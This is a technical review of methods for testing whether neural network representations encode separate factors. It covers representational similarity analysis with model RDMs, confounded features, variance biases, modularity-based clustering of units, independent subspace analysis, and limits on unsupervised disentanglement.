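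An overall similarity score between two systems doesn't identify factors either. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.55 between the similarity matrices of people and VGG-16, an image classifier, for pictures of objects. Objects that are similar in one matrix tend to be similar in the other, but the correlation doesn't identify which properties of the objects account for this.

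### Model RDMs and their weights

A model RDM holds the distances that a group would produce if it encoded one factor and nothing else. For a factor with numerical values s, the simplest version uses squared differences:

mᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)²

For the dots, the colour model is 4 for every pair that differs in colour and 0 for every other pair. This is the same as the RDM of the unit u1. For a factor without a natural order, such as shape, researchers can enter 0 for "same" and 1 for "different".

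When a factor has more than two values, the model also depends on an assumption about their spacing. Suppose the dots can appear on the left, in the middle or on the right, coded as −1, 0 and +1. The model distance is 1 between neighbouring positions and 4 between the two ends. A group with one unit per position, each active only for its own position, would give 2 for all three pairs. This group encodes only position, but the model fits it badly because the assumed spacing is wrong.

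To test several factors at once, the researcher regresses the group's RDM on all their model RDMs:

d = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + residual

A weighted sum works because squared distances add up over units. In the balanced set of dots, the weight of colour is the sum of the squared strengths of the group's responses to it, unit by unit, so it cannot be negative. *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (2022) describes a common version of the procedure. This version lists the lower triangle of each RDM, rescales each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and runs the regression separately for each trained network. A t-test then checks whether the average weight over the networks differs from zero.

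For the dots, there are three models to include: colour, position and their product s1 × s2.

| Group | Colour weight | Position weight | Product weight | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {u1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| {r1} | ½ | ½ | 0 | +4 and −4 for the two pairs that differ in both factors |
| {u3} | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| {u1, u2} or {r1, r2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

These weights come from a regression without a constant term. Adding a constant, or subtracting the means as in the rescaled version, makes the product model redundant in such a small design, because the three models add up to 8 for every pair. If the researcher leaves the product model out, the regression fits u3 perfectly with a constant of 8 and weights of −1 for both colour and position, neither of which u3 encodes on its own. Since real contributions to a squared distance are never negative, negative weights suggest that a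 factor or a combination of factors is missing from the list.

A group that carries only colour has a positive weight for colour, zero for everything else and no residual. A squared distance is a sum of non-negative terms, so if two dots that differ only in position have a distance of 0 in the group's RDM, every unit in the group has the same activation for both. If this is true of all such pairs, every unit depends on colour alone, whatever the distances between colours. Two groups form a modular code if neither depends on the other's factor in this way. Pohl and colleagues call a response sensitive to a factor if it carries information about that factor, and invariant to a second factor if it does not depend on the second when the first is fixed. They point out that an RDM can provide evidence of both.

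### When squared distances add

If a group or a whole layer carries two factors, a perfect fit by the two models has a different meaning. Suppose the stimuli form a complete factorial design, in which every value of one factor occurs with every value of the other. Let x(a, b) be the pattern for colour a and position b. The models fit perfectly if the squared distances obey a sum rule:

|x(a, b) − x(a′, b′)|² = D₁(a, a′) + D₂(b, b′)

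D₁ depends only on the two colours, and D₂ depends only on the two positions. This rule holds if and only if the pattern is a constant plus a colour part and a position part that lie in orthogonal subspaces.

One direction is easy to prove. If x(a, b) = c + f(a) + g(b), the difference between two patterns is a colour step, f(a) − f(a′), plus a position step, g(b) − g(b′). The steps are at right angles, so their dot product is zero and the squared distance between the patterns is the sum of the steps' squared lengths.

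For the other direction, assume the sum rule and take the four patterns p = x(a, b), q = x(a′, b), r = x(a′, b′) and t = x(a, b′). Any four points satisfy:

|p − q + r − t|² = |p − q|² + |q − r|² + |r − t|² + |t − p|² − |p − r|² − |q − t|²

By the sum rule, the four sides contribute 2D₁ + 2D₂, and so do the two diagonals, so the right-hand side is zero. Therefore p − q = t − r, so a change of colour moves the pattern by the same step at either position, and the code is a sum of a colour part and a position part. The sum rule also gives |p − r|² = |p − q|² + |q − r|², so the colour step and the position step are at right angles by Pythagoras' theorem. This is true for every choice of colours and positions, so the two subspaces are orthogonal. Applying the argument to two factors at a time extends it to any number of factors.

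The separate code passes because its distances are 4 for a change of colour, 4 for a change of position and 4 + 4 = 8 for a change of both. Adding the unit u3 = s1 × s2 breaks the rule that the distance for both changes equals the sum of the distances for each change alone. This unit adds 4 to the distance between dots that differ in one factor and nothing to the distance between dots that differ in both. All six distances therefore become 8, but the rule requires 8 + 8 = 16 for the pairs that differ in both.

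| Code | Position differs | Colour differs | Red-left and blue-right | Red-right and blue-left | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 and u2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | holds |
| r1 and r2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | holds |
| u1, u2 and u3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | fails |
| s1 and s1 + s2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 4 | fails |

The two failures have different causes. With u3, changing blue to red moves the pattern by (+2, 0, +2) on the left but by (+2, 0, −2) on the right, so the effect of colour depends on position. In the code with units s1 and s1 + s2, each factor always has the same effect, and the average of the two diagonals, 12, equals 8 + 4. But the diagonals are unequal because the colour and position steps are not at right angles.

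The separate and rotated codes both pass because they have the same RDM, so the check shows that a layer's code is orthogonal but not that it is modular. RDMs of smaller groups can distinguish the two codes. {r1} and {r2} each have weights of ½ for both factors, which shows mixing that is not visible in the layer's RDM.

### Missing combinations

An incomplete set of stimuli can make a group appear to encode a factor that it ignores. If the red-right dot is missing, colour and position correlate at 0.5 across the remaining three dots. The centred score between u1, which encodes only colour, and the model RDM of position then rises from 0 to 0.25, although the network has not changed.

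Regressing on both models still gives the correct weights of 1 and 0, because the remaining dots include one pair that differs only in colour and one that differs only in position. If the blue-left dot is missing too, the only pair left differs in both. The two model RDMs are then identical, so regression cannot separate the two factors.

Missing stimuli can also hide an interaction. Suppose the separate code has an extra unit that responds only to red-right dots. If the stimulus set doesn't include that dot, the unit never responds and the distances still satisfy 4 + 4 = 8. A complete design avoids this problem, but the number of stimuli grows quickly with the number of factors, and ten binary factors have 1,024 combinations. Holding eight of them fixed while crossing the other two requires only four stimuli, but doesn't show whether the result would change at other values of the eight.

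In fMRI data, the order of the stimuli can also produce a false match, as in the simulations by Diedrichsen and colleagues. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found a large such effect in a task with 16 conditions, some of which often preceded certain others. When they put random noise through the same analysis as the recordings from one frontal region, the resulting similarity matrix accounted for about 84% of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the region's matrix.

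### Confounded features

A researcher can cross the factors on a list, but photographs also vary in many ways that nobody has listed. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested how far an unlisted feature can mislead RSA. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories such as dogs and ships. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose location depended on the category. These copies classified the altered photographs perfectly but performed near chance without the pixel, so they had learned to rely on it. The first network performed equally well with and without the pixel.

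An algorithm chose the ten pixel locations. In one condition, it adjusted them until the distances between locations had a rank correlation above 0.90 with the first network's distances between categories. In a second condition it aimed for a correlation near zero, and in a third for a negative correlation. On the altered photographs, the networks from the first condition matched the RDM of the normal network about as well as two normal networks match each other. The networks from the other two conditions matched it much less closely. On the original photographs, the networks from all three conditions matched it poorly.

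Dujmović and colleagues call the high score a mimic effect, because networks that use different features produce similar distances, and call its dependence on the test images a modulation effect. A feature can mimic a factor with many values only if it matches the whole pattern of distances, but a binary factor has only one distance to match, so any feature that always accompanies it can mimic it. If all the red dots were also bright, for example, a unit that responded only to brightness would fit the colour model perfectly.

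The same thing happened with brain data. The researchers took 3,200 images in eight categories, which other scientists had shown to macaques, and added a 5 × 5 pixel patch to each. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' IT cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, provided the patch locations followed the monkeys' RDM.

In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed that a confound can produce a match without being fitted to a brain's distances. They placed the pixels by hand, following only the hierarchy of the categories, so that the locations for animate things lay close together, with faces closer to each other than to bodies. They then compared the networks with human IT cortex, using the 92 images from the 2008 study by Kriegeskorte and colleagues. Averaged over five such arrangements, the networks matched the human RDM as well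 as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. This makes natural confounds plausible, because colour, texture and shape all tend to be more alike within a branch of such a hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that a confound caused any published match.

In *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), who defend RSA, had already described what the method leaves out. It discards first where each neuron lies and then how each one is tuned, keeping the distances between activity patterns. If the neurons have equal, independent noise, these distances still determine what a decoder can extract from the whole population. On this view, the matching RDMs correctly indicate that the two networks separate the ten categories to similar degrees on the altered photographs,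 but it is a mistake to conclude that they use the same features to do so. Dujmović and colleagues agree that it is useful to ignore how information is spread over neurons, but object that the distances also leave out which properties of the stimuli produced them.

A more radical defence is that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, so systems with equal RDMs have equal representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the similarity between two systems would still depend on the choice of test images. The defence also doesn't help determine whether a group of units encodes colour or brightness, since that question is about the stimuli.

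Dujmović and colleagues regard model RDMs built from explicit hypotheses as a sound use of RSA, and see the main danger in using another complex system as the model. They also recommend controlled experiments to rule out confounds. For a group that fits the colour model, one could vary brightness while holding colour fixed, and check that the distances stay at zero.

### Two tasks in one network

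Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, used model RDMs to examine how networks organise two tasks. Each image contained a blurred spot. One task was to report the spot's horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and an extra input indicated which task to do. The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units. Some started with large random weights, which let them learn quickly with little change to the hidden layer ("lazy" learning). Others started with very small weights, so the hidden layer had to develop its own structure ("rich" learning).

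The researchers compared three models. With colour and position as the two judgements, and a third coordinate for the task, they would be:

| Model | Pattern in the colour task | Pattern in the position task |
|---|---|---|
| grid | (s1, s2, +1) | (s1, s2, −1) |
| orthogonal | (s1, 0, +1) | (0, s2, −1) |
| parallel | (s1, 0, +1) | (s2, 0, −1) |

The grid model keeps both factors in both tasks. The orthogonal model drops the irrelevant factor and places the two relevant ones on perpendicular axes, while the parallel model places them on the same axis. The grid model fitted the lazy networks best and the orthogonal model fitted the rich networks best. The parallel model fitted worse than either.

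The grid model satisfies the sum rule for colour, position and task, but the orthogonal model, despite its name, does not. In the orthogonal model, a change of colour gives a squared distance of 4 in the colour task and 0 in the position task, so the effect of colour depends on the task. A researcher who looked only for additive distances would therefore favour the lazy networks, although the rich ones kept the two tasks further apart and tolerated more noise in their inputs.

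The fit could not show whether the two tasks used different units, since any rotation of the hidden layer would have fitted equally well. Flesch and colleagues looked at the units directly. In the rich networks, up to about 60% of the hidden units responded in only one of the tasks. Silencing all of these units lowered accuracy to about 70%, and silencing the units for one task impaired only that task. Silencing the units that responded in both tasks made no difference. In the lazy networks, it hardly mattered which kind of unit the researchers silenced. The evidence for separate groups of units came from single-unit responses and silencing, after RSA had identified the geometry.

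Flesch and colleagues found similar geometry in people who judged pictures of trees by the density of either their leaves or their branches. The orthogonal model fitted fMRI activity best in three frontal and parietal regions, whereas early visual cortex mainly reflected branch density in both tasks. Recordings from two macaques gave weaker support, as the orthogonal model fitted best in one animal but a single feature dominated in the other. Flesch and colleagues later issued a correction because they had switched the labels for colour and motion in the macaque figures.

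A network can perform well without using orthogonal activity patterns for different stages of a task. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* compares recordings from mice with several kinds of network trained to predict the next sensory input in the animals' task. In the mice, learning made the hippocampal patterns for different stages orthogonal, even where the sensory input was the same. Some recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one step to the next, reached high accuracy while their patterns for different stages remained highly correlated. Transformers also predicted accurately, but they formed orthogonal patterns only when their training explicitly encouraged it. High accuracy is possible without fully orthogonal patterns because the patterns only have to be orthogonal in the few dimensions from which the network reads its prediction.

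In the dots example, if a layer contains u1, u2 and u3 but the next layer ignores u3, distances over the whole layer violate the sum rule even though distances over u1 and u2 alone satisfy it. This happens because an RDM weights each dimension by its variance, whether or not the next layer uses it.

### Simple features dominate the distances

A factor can also be essential to a network's behaviour yet contribute very little variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network trained to report two properties of a string of binary inputs. A weighted sum of the inputs was enough to compute the easy property, while the hard one was highly non-linear. The network made no errors on either property when given new inputs, and its last layer used a linear classification for both. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for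 over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

In the dot example, scaling the colour unit to ±3.16 and leaving the position unit at ±1 gives a similar ratio. The squared distances are then 4 for a change of position, 40 for a change of colour and 44 for both. The colour model alone accounts for 99% of the variance in these distances. The position model correlates with them at −0.42, although the sign of the position unit gives the position of every dot without error. Regression on both models returns the correct weights, 10 and 1, but a researcher who did not think to include position would see an almost perfect colour code. They could notice the omission because dots of the same colour in different positions have a distance of 4 instead of 0.

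In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar under RSA to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property did not look very similar to each other. In another comparison, networks that had learned several hard properties resembled each other less than they resembled networks that had learned several easy properties from the same inputs. A noise ceiling computed from separately trained copies can be misleading, because a model that computes none of the hard properties may match the hard-property networks better than those networks match each other.

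Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the variance. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another reason is that networks can compute the same non-linear property with representations that are not linear transformations of each other. If the task is to report whether a dot is a "matching" kind (red-left or blue-right), one network might have a ReLU unit that responds only to red-left and another that responds only to blue-right. A second network might have one unit for red-right and one for blue-left. The sum of the two activations gives the answer in either network. But red-right and blue-left produce the same activations in the first network, while red-left and blue-right do in the second. The squared distances for the six pairs of dot kinds are (1,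 1, 2, 0, 1, 1) in the first network and (1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1) in the second, which have a correlation of −1, even though the networks solve the same task equally well.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar imbalances in convolutional networks and transformers, and under various training methods. How common a feature is in the data also affects its share of the variance. They concede that "bias" may be the wrong word for the representations, because the differences in variance reflect real differences between the features and affect how large a disturbance is needed to change the network's behaviour. They are concerned about bias in the conclusions researchers draw. RSA correctly detects that the two kinds of network share the easy computation, but it can easily miss that one of them also performs a hard one.

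Changing the measure would not solve the problem. Weighting every dimension equally would amplify noise, because at most two dimensions of the layer before the output can affect the two answers. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually intervene on features that a variance-based method has already found. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible. In their example, the strongly represented features cannot explain how the network outputs the hard property correctly, so a researcher would know that the list of factors was incomplete.

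## Finding groups from the correlations between single units

A test of independence needs two groups of units to compare, but a trained network's units aren't already sorted into groups. A layer of 64 units can be split in two in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways, too many to try them all. Lange and colleagues wanted to automate the search, and first considered looking for groups whose representations were as dissimilar as possible. But the existing measures depend so heavily on the number of units in a group that such a search could favour certain sizes regardless of what the units encode. So they compared single units, which form only 2,016 pairs in a layer of 64, and grouped them into clusters with high similarity within each cluster and low similarity between clusters.

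### The Q score

Their simplest similarity measure is the absolute covariance of two units over the stimuli, or its rescaled version, the absolute correlation. Taking the absolute value makes a unit and its negative count as copies, which is sensible because u1 and −u1 both encode the colour of a dot.

To score a proposed grouping, the researchers put the similarities in a table with one row and one column per unit. They set the diagonal to zero and divide every entry by the total, so that the table adds up to 1. The score is:

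Q = Σ (e_g − d_g²)

The sum runs over the groups g. The term e_g is the share of all similarity that lies between units of group g. The term d_g is the share in those units' rows, including their similarity to units outside the group. Its square is the share expected within the group by chance, under a null model in which each unit's similarity is spread over the others in proportion to their total similarity. A group raises Q only if its units resemble each other more than this. Without the null model, a single group containing the whole layer would always score highest.

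Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman introduced this approach to find communities in networks, such as groups of friends in a social network. Network scientists call Q "modularity". However, computing Q doesn't use the factor values, so a layer with a high Q does not necessarily have a modular code.

Suppose a layer has two copies of the colour unit, u1 and u1′, and two of the position unit, u2 and u2′. The correlation is 1 within each pair of copies and 0 between the pairs. If each pair forms a group, each group has e = d = ½, so Q = 2 × (½ − ¼) = ½. With c equal-sized groups of perfect copies and no similarity between groups, Q = 1 − 1/c.

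If the layer has only one unit per factor, as in the original separate code, every similarity is zero and Q is undefined. The method can detect a group only if several units behave similarly. Q also doesn't depend on the overall strength of the similarities. If the correlation within both pairs of copies fell from 1 to 0.01, Q would still be ½, because dividing by the total would restore the same table. Two copies each of the rotated units r1 and r2 also give ½, because r1 and r2 are uncorrelated, even though they are dependent and mix the factors.

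Finding the best grouping is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. Lange and colleagues therefore approximate the best grouping in two stages. They first subtract the null model from the table, split the layer by the signs of the entries in the result's leading eigenvector, and keep splitting the parts as long as Q rises. Then they repeatedly pick a random unit and reassign it, usually to a group that gives a high Q but sometimes to a worse one, so the search can escape a poor solution. The search also determines the number of groups.

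### A null model designed for links

The null model suits networks of links better than correlations. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013) show in *Community detection for correlation matrices* that it is inconsistent with the properties of correlation matrices, and that the resulting bias grows as the true groups differ more in size. Suppose a layer has ten copies of the colour unit and two of the position unit. Each colour unit has a high total similarity, so the null model predicts some similarity between it and the position units. But if colour and position are independent, their true correlation is zero however many copies there are.

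MacMahon and Garlaschelli base their null models on random matrix theory, which predicts the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of N unrelated variables over T observations. For large N and T, these eigenvalues lie between (1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))². With 64 units, this range is 0.85 to 1.17 for 10,000 stimuli and 0.04 to 3.24 for 100 stimuli. Only eigenvalues above the range count as evidence of structure.

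This correction works well for stock returns, the application in their paper, but it does not carry over directly to a search for factors. It uses signed correlations, so it would put u1 and −u1 in different groups. Absolute correlations avoid this, but they are never negative, and *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) points out that if all the correlations are positive, the simplest of these null models puts everything in one group. The issue is still open in other fields too. *Community detection in subject-subject networks from psychometrics data* (2026) finds the standard null model insufficient for similarities between people's questionnaire answers.

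Because the search maximises Q, it will usually find a positive value even among unrelated units. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) therefore also maximises Q for randomised matrices and compares the results. With one of its null models, none of five real datasets had significant groups. Lange and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, which shows what training adds. But untrained units are also correlated, because they receive the same pixels through random connections. A researcher could estimate the Q of independent units by shuffling each column of the response matrix separately.

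### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two units that respond alike may still affect the output differently. Lange and colleagues call a measure "upstream" if it concerns what drives the units and "downstream" if it concerns what the units do to the output. They used two of each:

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Type |
|---|---|---|
| covariance | their activations vary together over the stimuli | upstream |
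| input sensitivity | small changes to the same pixels affect both | upstream |
| output sensitivity | small changes to either unit affect the same outputs | downstream |
| loss Hessian | changing one unit alters how much the other affects the network's error | downstream |

Each sensitivity is the dot product of two lists of derivatives, averaged over the stimuli before the absolute value is taken. Each measure also has a version rescaled to prevent a few highly variable units from dominating, which makes eight measures in all.

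The two upstream measures can disagree if the factors are correlated. Suppose colour and position enter a network as two separate inputs with a correlation of 0.6. The units u1 and u2 then also have a correlation of 0.6, but their input sensitivity is zero because a small change to either input affects only one of them. Input sensitivity is therefore the better guide to a modular code here. But it can't detect the rotated code, because the derivatives of r1 with respect to the two inputs are (0.71, 0.71) and those of r2 are (0.71, −0.71), so their dot product is also zero.

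Upstream and downstream measures can disagree completely. For example, the layer with two copies of each unit could feed two outputs, u1 + u2 and u1′ − u2′. Correlation gives the groups {u1, u1′} and {u2, u2′}. Output sensitivity gives {u1, u2} and {u1′, u2′}, because u1 and u2 affect the first output equally, while u1′ and u2′ affect only the second. Each grouping has a Q of ½ on its own measure and −½ on the other, where all the similarity lies between groups.

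Both groupings are valid. The first shows where the layer encodes colour, and the second shows which units to change to alter one output, at least for small changes. A researcher has to intervene on the running network to confirm a prediction about the effect of changing those units.

### What the digit networks showed

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on handwritten digits, nine for each of 30 settings of regularisation (techniques that restrain a network during training). They discarded 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80%, leaving 249. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They computed all the similarities from test images.

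The researchers compared three kinds of regularisation. L2 penalises the squares of the connection weights, L1 penalises their absolute values, and dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, and L1 to raise Q by removing connections between parts of the network. They expected L2 to have almost no effect because it does not favour any particular axes. They also expected all eight measures to give similar results.

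All four predictions were wrong to some degree. Dropout raised Q the most, particularly for the upstream measures. L2 raised it too, while L1 had a surprisingly weak effect.

Dropout hardly changed the number of groups. It raised Q by making the units within each group near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. Suppose that in the four-unit layer the correlation is 0.4 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs. Similarity within pairs is then two thirds of the total, so Q is 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17. If the units within each pair become perfect copies and nothing else changes, Q doubles to 0.33. The layer is then more redundant, but its groups are no more independent of each other than before.

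The number of groups is also weak evidence that a network has learned separate factors. The search usually found between two and six groups in a layer, and training made little difference to this number. Lange and colleagues suggest that the number mostly reflects the digit images.

The four upstream measures produced similar groups, as did the four downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream ones. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also made the upstream and downstream groups slightly more similar.

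A reviewer pointed out that different groupings may have almost the same Q, so the disagreement could have arisen by chance in the search. The researchers therefore scored the groups from each measure on the similarities from every other measure, as in the example with two outputs. The results largely confirmed the division between upstream and downstream.

The published version adds networks with 256 units per layer and networks with five hidden layers. The upstream and downstream groups also differed in these networks. Dropout still raised Q in the wide networks, but by much less compared with the other techniques. In the deep networks, dropout's advantage was even larger for upstream measures, mainly because of the early layers.

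These networks are all small, fully connected and trained on one simple task. Lange and colleagues say it is not obvious that recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution, and that the two kinds of measure may agree better in larger models with more structured tasks. The digit images also have no labels for independent factors such as slant or stroke width. The experiment therefore shows how the measures behave, but not whether any group encodes a separate factor.

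### Independent pairs, dependent groups

Clustering by pairs also assumes that two groups are independent if every unit in one is independent of every unit in the other. This assumption fails for two independent fair random signs, a and b, and their product ab, like the units u1, u2 and u3 from the first section. Any two of them determine the third, but every pair is independent, so the distance correlations between single units are all zero, and a more sensitive measure of pairs would not detect the dependence either.

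Input sensitivity also fails to detect the connection if the network computes u3 by multiplying its two inputs. A small change in colour then changes u3 by an amount proportional to position, which is +1 for half the dots and −1 for the other half, so the average change is zero. Taking the absolute value before averaging would reveal the connection.

If the layer has two copies of each of the three units, the method finds three perfect groups with a Q of 0.67. This Q is higher than the 0.5 for a layer with two copies each of u1 and u2, although there are still only two factors and the third group depends entirely on the other two.

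Lange and colleagues call such cases pathological, and the correlations do hide the dependence completely only when the properties are perfectly balanced. If 60% of the dots are red and colour remains independent of position, u2 and u3 have a correlation of 0.2. A search could use this correlation, but it is very low for a unit that the other two determine completely. Such combinations are also useful for networks to compute, since a task may depend on whether two properties match.

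### Independent subspace analysis

Statisticians have studied how to find independent groups for decades, under the name independent subspace analysis (ISA). ISA assumes that the observed signals are weighted sums of hidden sources, and that these sources form groups. Sources within a group may depend on each other, but the groups are independent. For example, electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen record both her heartbeat and the fetus's. According to *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021), the components of each heartbeat depend on each other, but the two sets of components are independent. If every group has only one source, ISA reduces to independent component analysis (ICA).

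ISA fits its weights by minimising the mutual information between groups. It cannot determine the axes within a group, because any invertible linear transformation inside the group leaves the group just as independent of the others.

Under some conditions, a much simpler procedure is enough: run ICA to find single dimensions, then sort them into groups. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that this works if the sources u₁, u₂, … within each group satisfy:

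H(Σ wᵢuᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢ² H(uᵢ)

Here H is the entropy of a continuous variable, and the inequality must hold for all weights whose squares add up to 1. It means that a weighted sum of a group's sources never has less entropy than the weighted average of their individual entropies.

The proof starts by rescaling the signals so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which leaves only a rotation unknown. ICA chooses the rotation that minimises the total entropy of the single dimensions. Each dimension is a weighted sum of all the sources. Because the groups are independent, a standard inequality shows that a dimension's entropy is at least the weighted average of the groups' contributions, and the condition extends this bound to the single sources. In a rotation, the squared weights on each source add up to 1 over all the dimensions, so the total entropy cannot fall below that of the original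 sources. The original sources are therefore a solution for ICA, and the only remaining step is to group them.

The condition holds for groups with a spherically symmetric distribution, for pairs whose joint distribution is unchanged by a 90-degree rotation, and for some weakly dependent pairs. Nobody has a complete list of the groups for which the two-step procedure works.

Lange and colleagues justify clustering single units by citing *Contrast Functions for Independent Subspace Analysis* (Palmer and Makeig, 2012), which shows that basic ICA can solve the ISA problem except for the separation within each group. But this result concerns the dimensions that ICA finds, and Lange and colleagues cluster the network's own units without running ICA first. With the rotated code, ICA would turn the axes back to colour and position, whereas clustering the units directly leaves r1 and r2 as they are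 and treats them as unrelated. Direct clustering therefore tests only whether the existing units fall into groups, and the theorems do not guarantee that such groups are independent.

The two-step procedure still needs a measure of dependence that suits groups. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz tested this in *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* with two hidden groups, each made of two random bits and their sum modulo 2. This is the a, b and ab construction written with zeros and ones. They mixed the six signals with a random rotation, applied ICA, and then swapped dimensions between the two groups whenever this lowered the measured dependence.

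One method measured dependence through covariances between functions of single dimensions, so it could not detect a connection that involves three of them. Two other methods applied kernels to whole groups of dimensions. With 5,000 samples, the kernel methods had an average error of 0.0017% out of a maximum of 100%. The first method's error was more than 15,000 times larger.

The dependence is therefore easy to detect with a measure computed on whole groups. But the experiment specified two groups of three in advance, which avoids the problem of group size that led Lange and colleagues to use pairs. For groups of unknown size, Szabó and colleagues themselves suggest clustering the dimensions by measures such as mutual information. They also report that independence between pairs is often a good approximation in practice.

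A researcher can combine the two approaches by using pairs to propose groups and then testing the groups as wholes. Szabó and colleagues give a formula that splits the total dependence among several groups into a sum. The first term is the mutual information between the first group and all the others together, the second is that between the second group and all those after it, and so on. For u1, u2 and u3, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0, so the total is 1 bit. Six groups therefore require only five tests, each of which could use distance correlation with shuffled stimuli. The tests need stimuli that the search for groups did not use.

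### Groups in larger networks

Research on larger networks has mostly used other definitions of a group. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues grouped units by the strength of the connections between them and ignored activations. They compared each network with versions of it whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. CHAI (2021), the research centre behind the study, reports that many networks trained with pruning and dropout were significantly more clusterable than random ones. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were too. Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain the effect of dropout here as well.

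A network can be more clusterable than a random one and still be hard to divide into separate clusters. A later study, whose abstract is on the website of the MATS research programme, found pretrained models "highly unclusterable", and its researchers had to add a term to the training objective to obtain separate clusters.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, used activations from three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They sorted text samples and units from all layers into modules at the same time, so that each module's units were strongly active on its own samples. Their objective multiplied the average activation within modules by a balance score, the harmonic mean of the module sizes. Without the balance score, the search could produce one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm moved one unit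 or sample at a time to whichever module gave the highest objective, until none changed module.

With ten modules in the smallest model, the algorithm scored 12.0 on this objective, compared with 7.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods, which do not optimise it. Yu and colleagues also report that their modules capture more meaningful topics. They call the modules "decoupled" because each unit belongs to exactly one. The objective contains no measure of dependence between modules, and the researcher chooses their number. The balance score also penalises modules of unequal size, even if a network devotes many more units to one function than to another.

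*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes instead that one neuron can take part in several functional networks, as in the brain. If so, any method that puts each unit in a single group will miss part of the organisation.

The dots example shows that units can be strongly active together without encoding separate factors. Yu and colleagues use the size of each activation and ignore its sign. In the separate code, every activation has a size of 1, so their method would find no groups. In the rotated code, r1 is active only for red-left and blue-right dots, and r2 only for the other two kinds. The method would therefore find two perfect modules in the rotated code, even though each unit mixes colour and position.

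## When training gives each unit its own factor

Units that pass every test of independence may not each encode a separate factor, because independent activity can arise in infinitely many other ways. Conversely, units that each encode a single factor can still be strongly dependent. The code a network learns depends on its activation function, the loss terms minimised in training, and the combinations of factor values in its training data.

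### Independent units that match no factor

Independent, normally distributed factors with equal variance stay independent under any rotation, as Hyvärinen and Oja showed. The reason lies in their joint density, here for a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The density depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change this distance, so the distribution can't be used to identify which pair of axes is colour and position.

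With other distributions, independent component analysis (ICA) can detect a rotation from the distribution of the mixed variables and undo it. But a neural network can also mix factors non-linearly, and that mixing can be undetectable from the distribution. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any independent factors with a joint density, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new variable depend on every factor but leave the joint distribution unchanged.

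One way to build such a transformation is to replace each factor value with the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotate the resulting point, and convert back to percentiles. Take two independent factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. The point (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), which the rotation leaves in place, so it returns to (0.5, 0.5). The point (0.84, 0.5) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71) after a 45-degree rotation, and finally (0.76, 0.76). Only the first factor changed between the two points, but both new variables rose from 0.5 to 0.76. The new variables are still independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1.

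The four dots have no density, so the theorem does not cover them, but they have the same ambiguity. Suppose a layer has only the position unit u2 and the unit u3 = s1 × s2, which shows whether a dot is "matching". The two units are independent and together identify every dot, yet neither encodes colour. Colour is the product of u2 and u3, just as u3 is the product of colour and position. Without labels, a researcher has no reason to prefer colour and position over match and position as the true factors.

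So if training does find the factors, something besides the data distribution must have favoured them. Locatello and colleagues call this an inductive bias, and it has to suit both the model and the data.

### What happened when training rewarded independence

Many researchers hoped that rewarding units for being independent would be enough to give each unit its own factor. They mostly used variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE's encoder turns each image into a mean and a variance for every latent unit, and its decoder reconstructs the image from random values drawn with those means and variances. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 VAEs on eight sets of images, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds.

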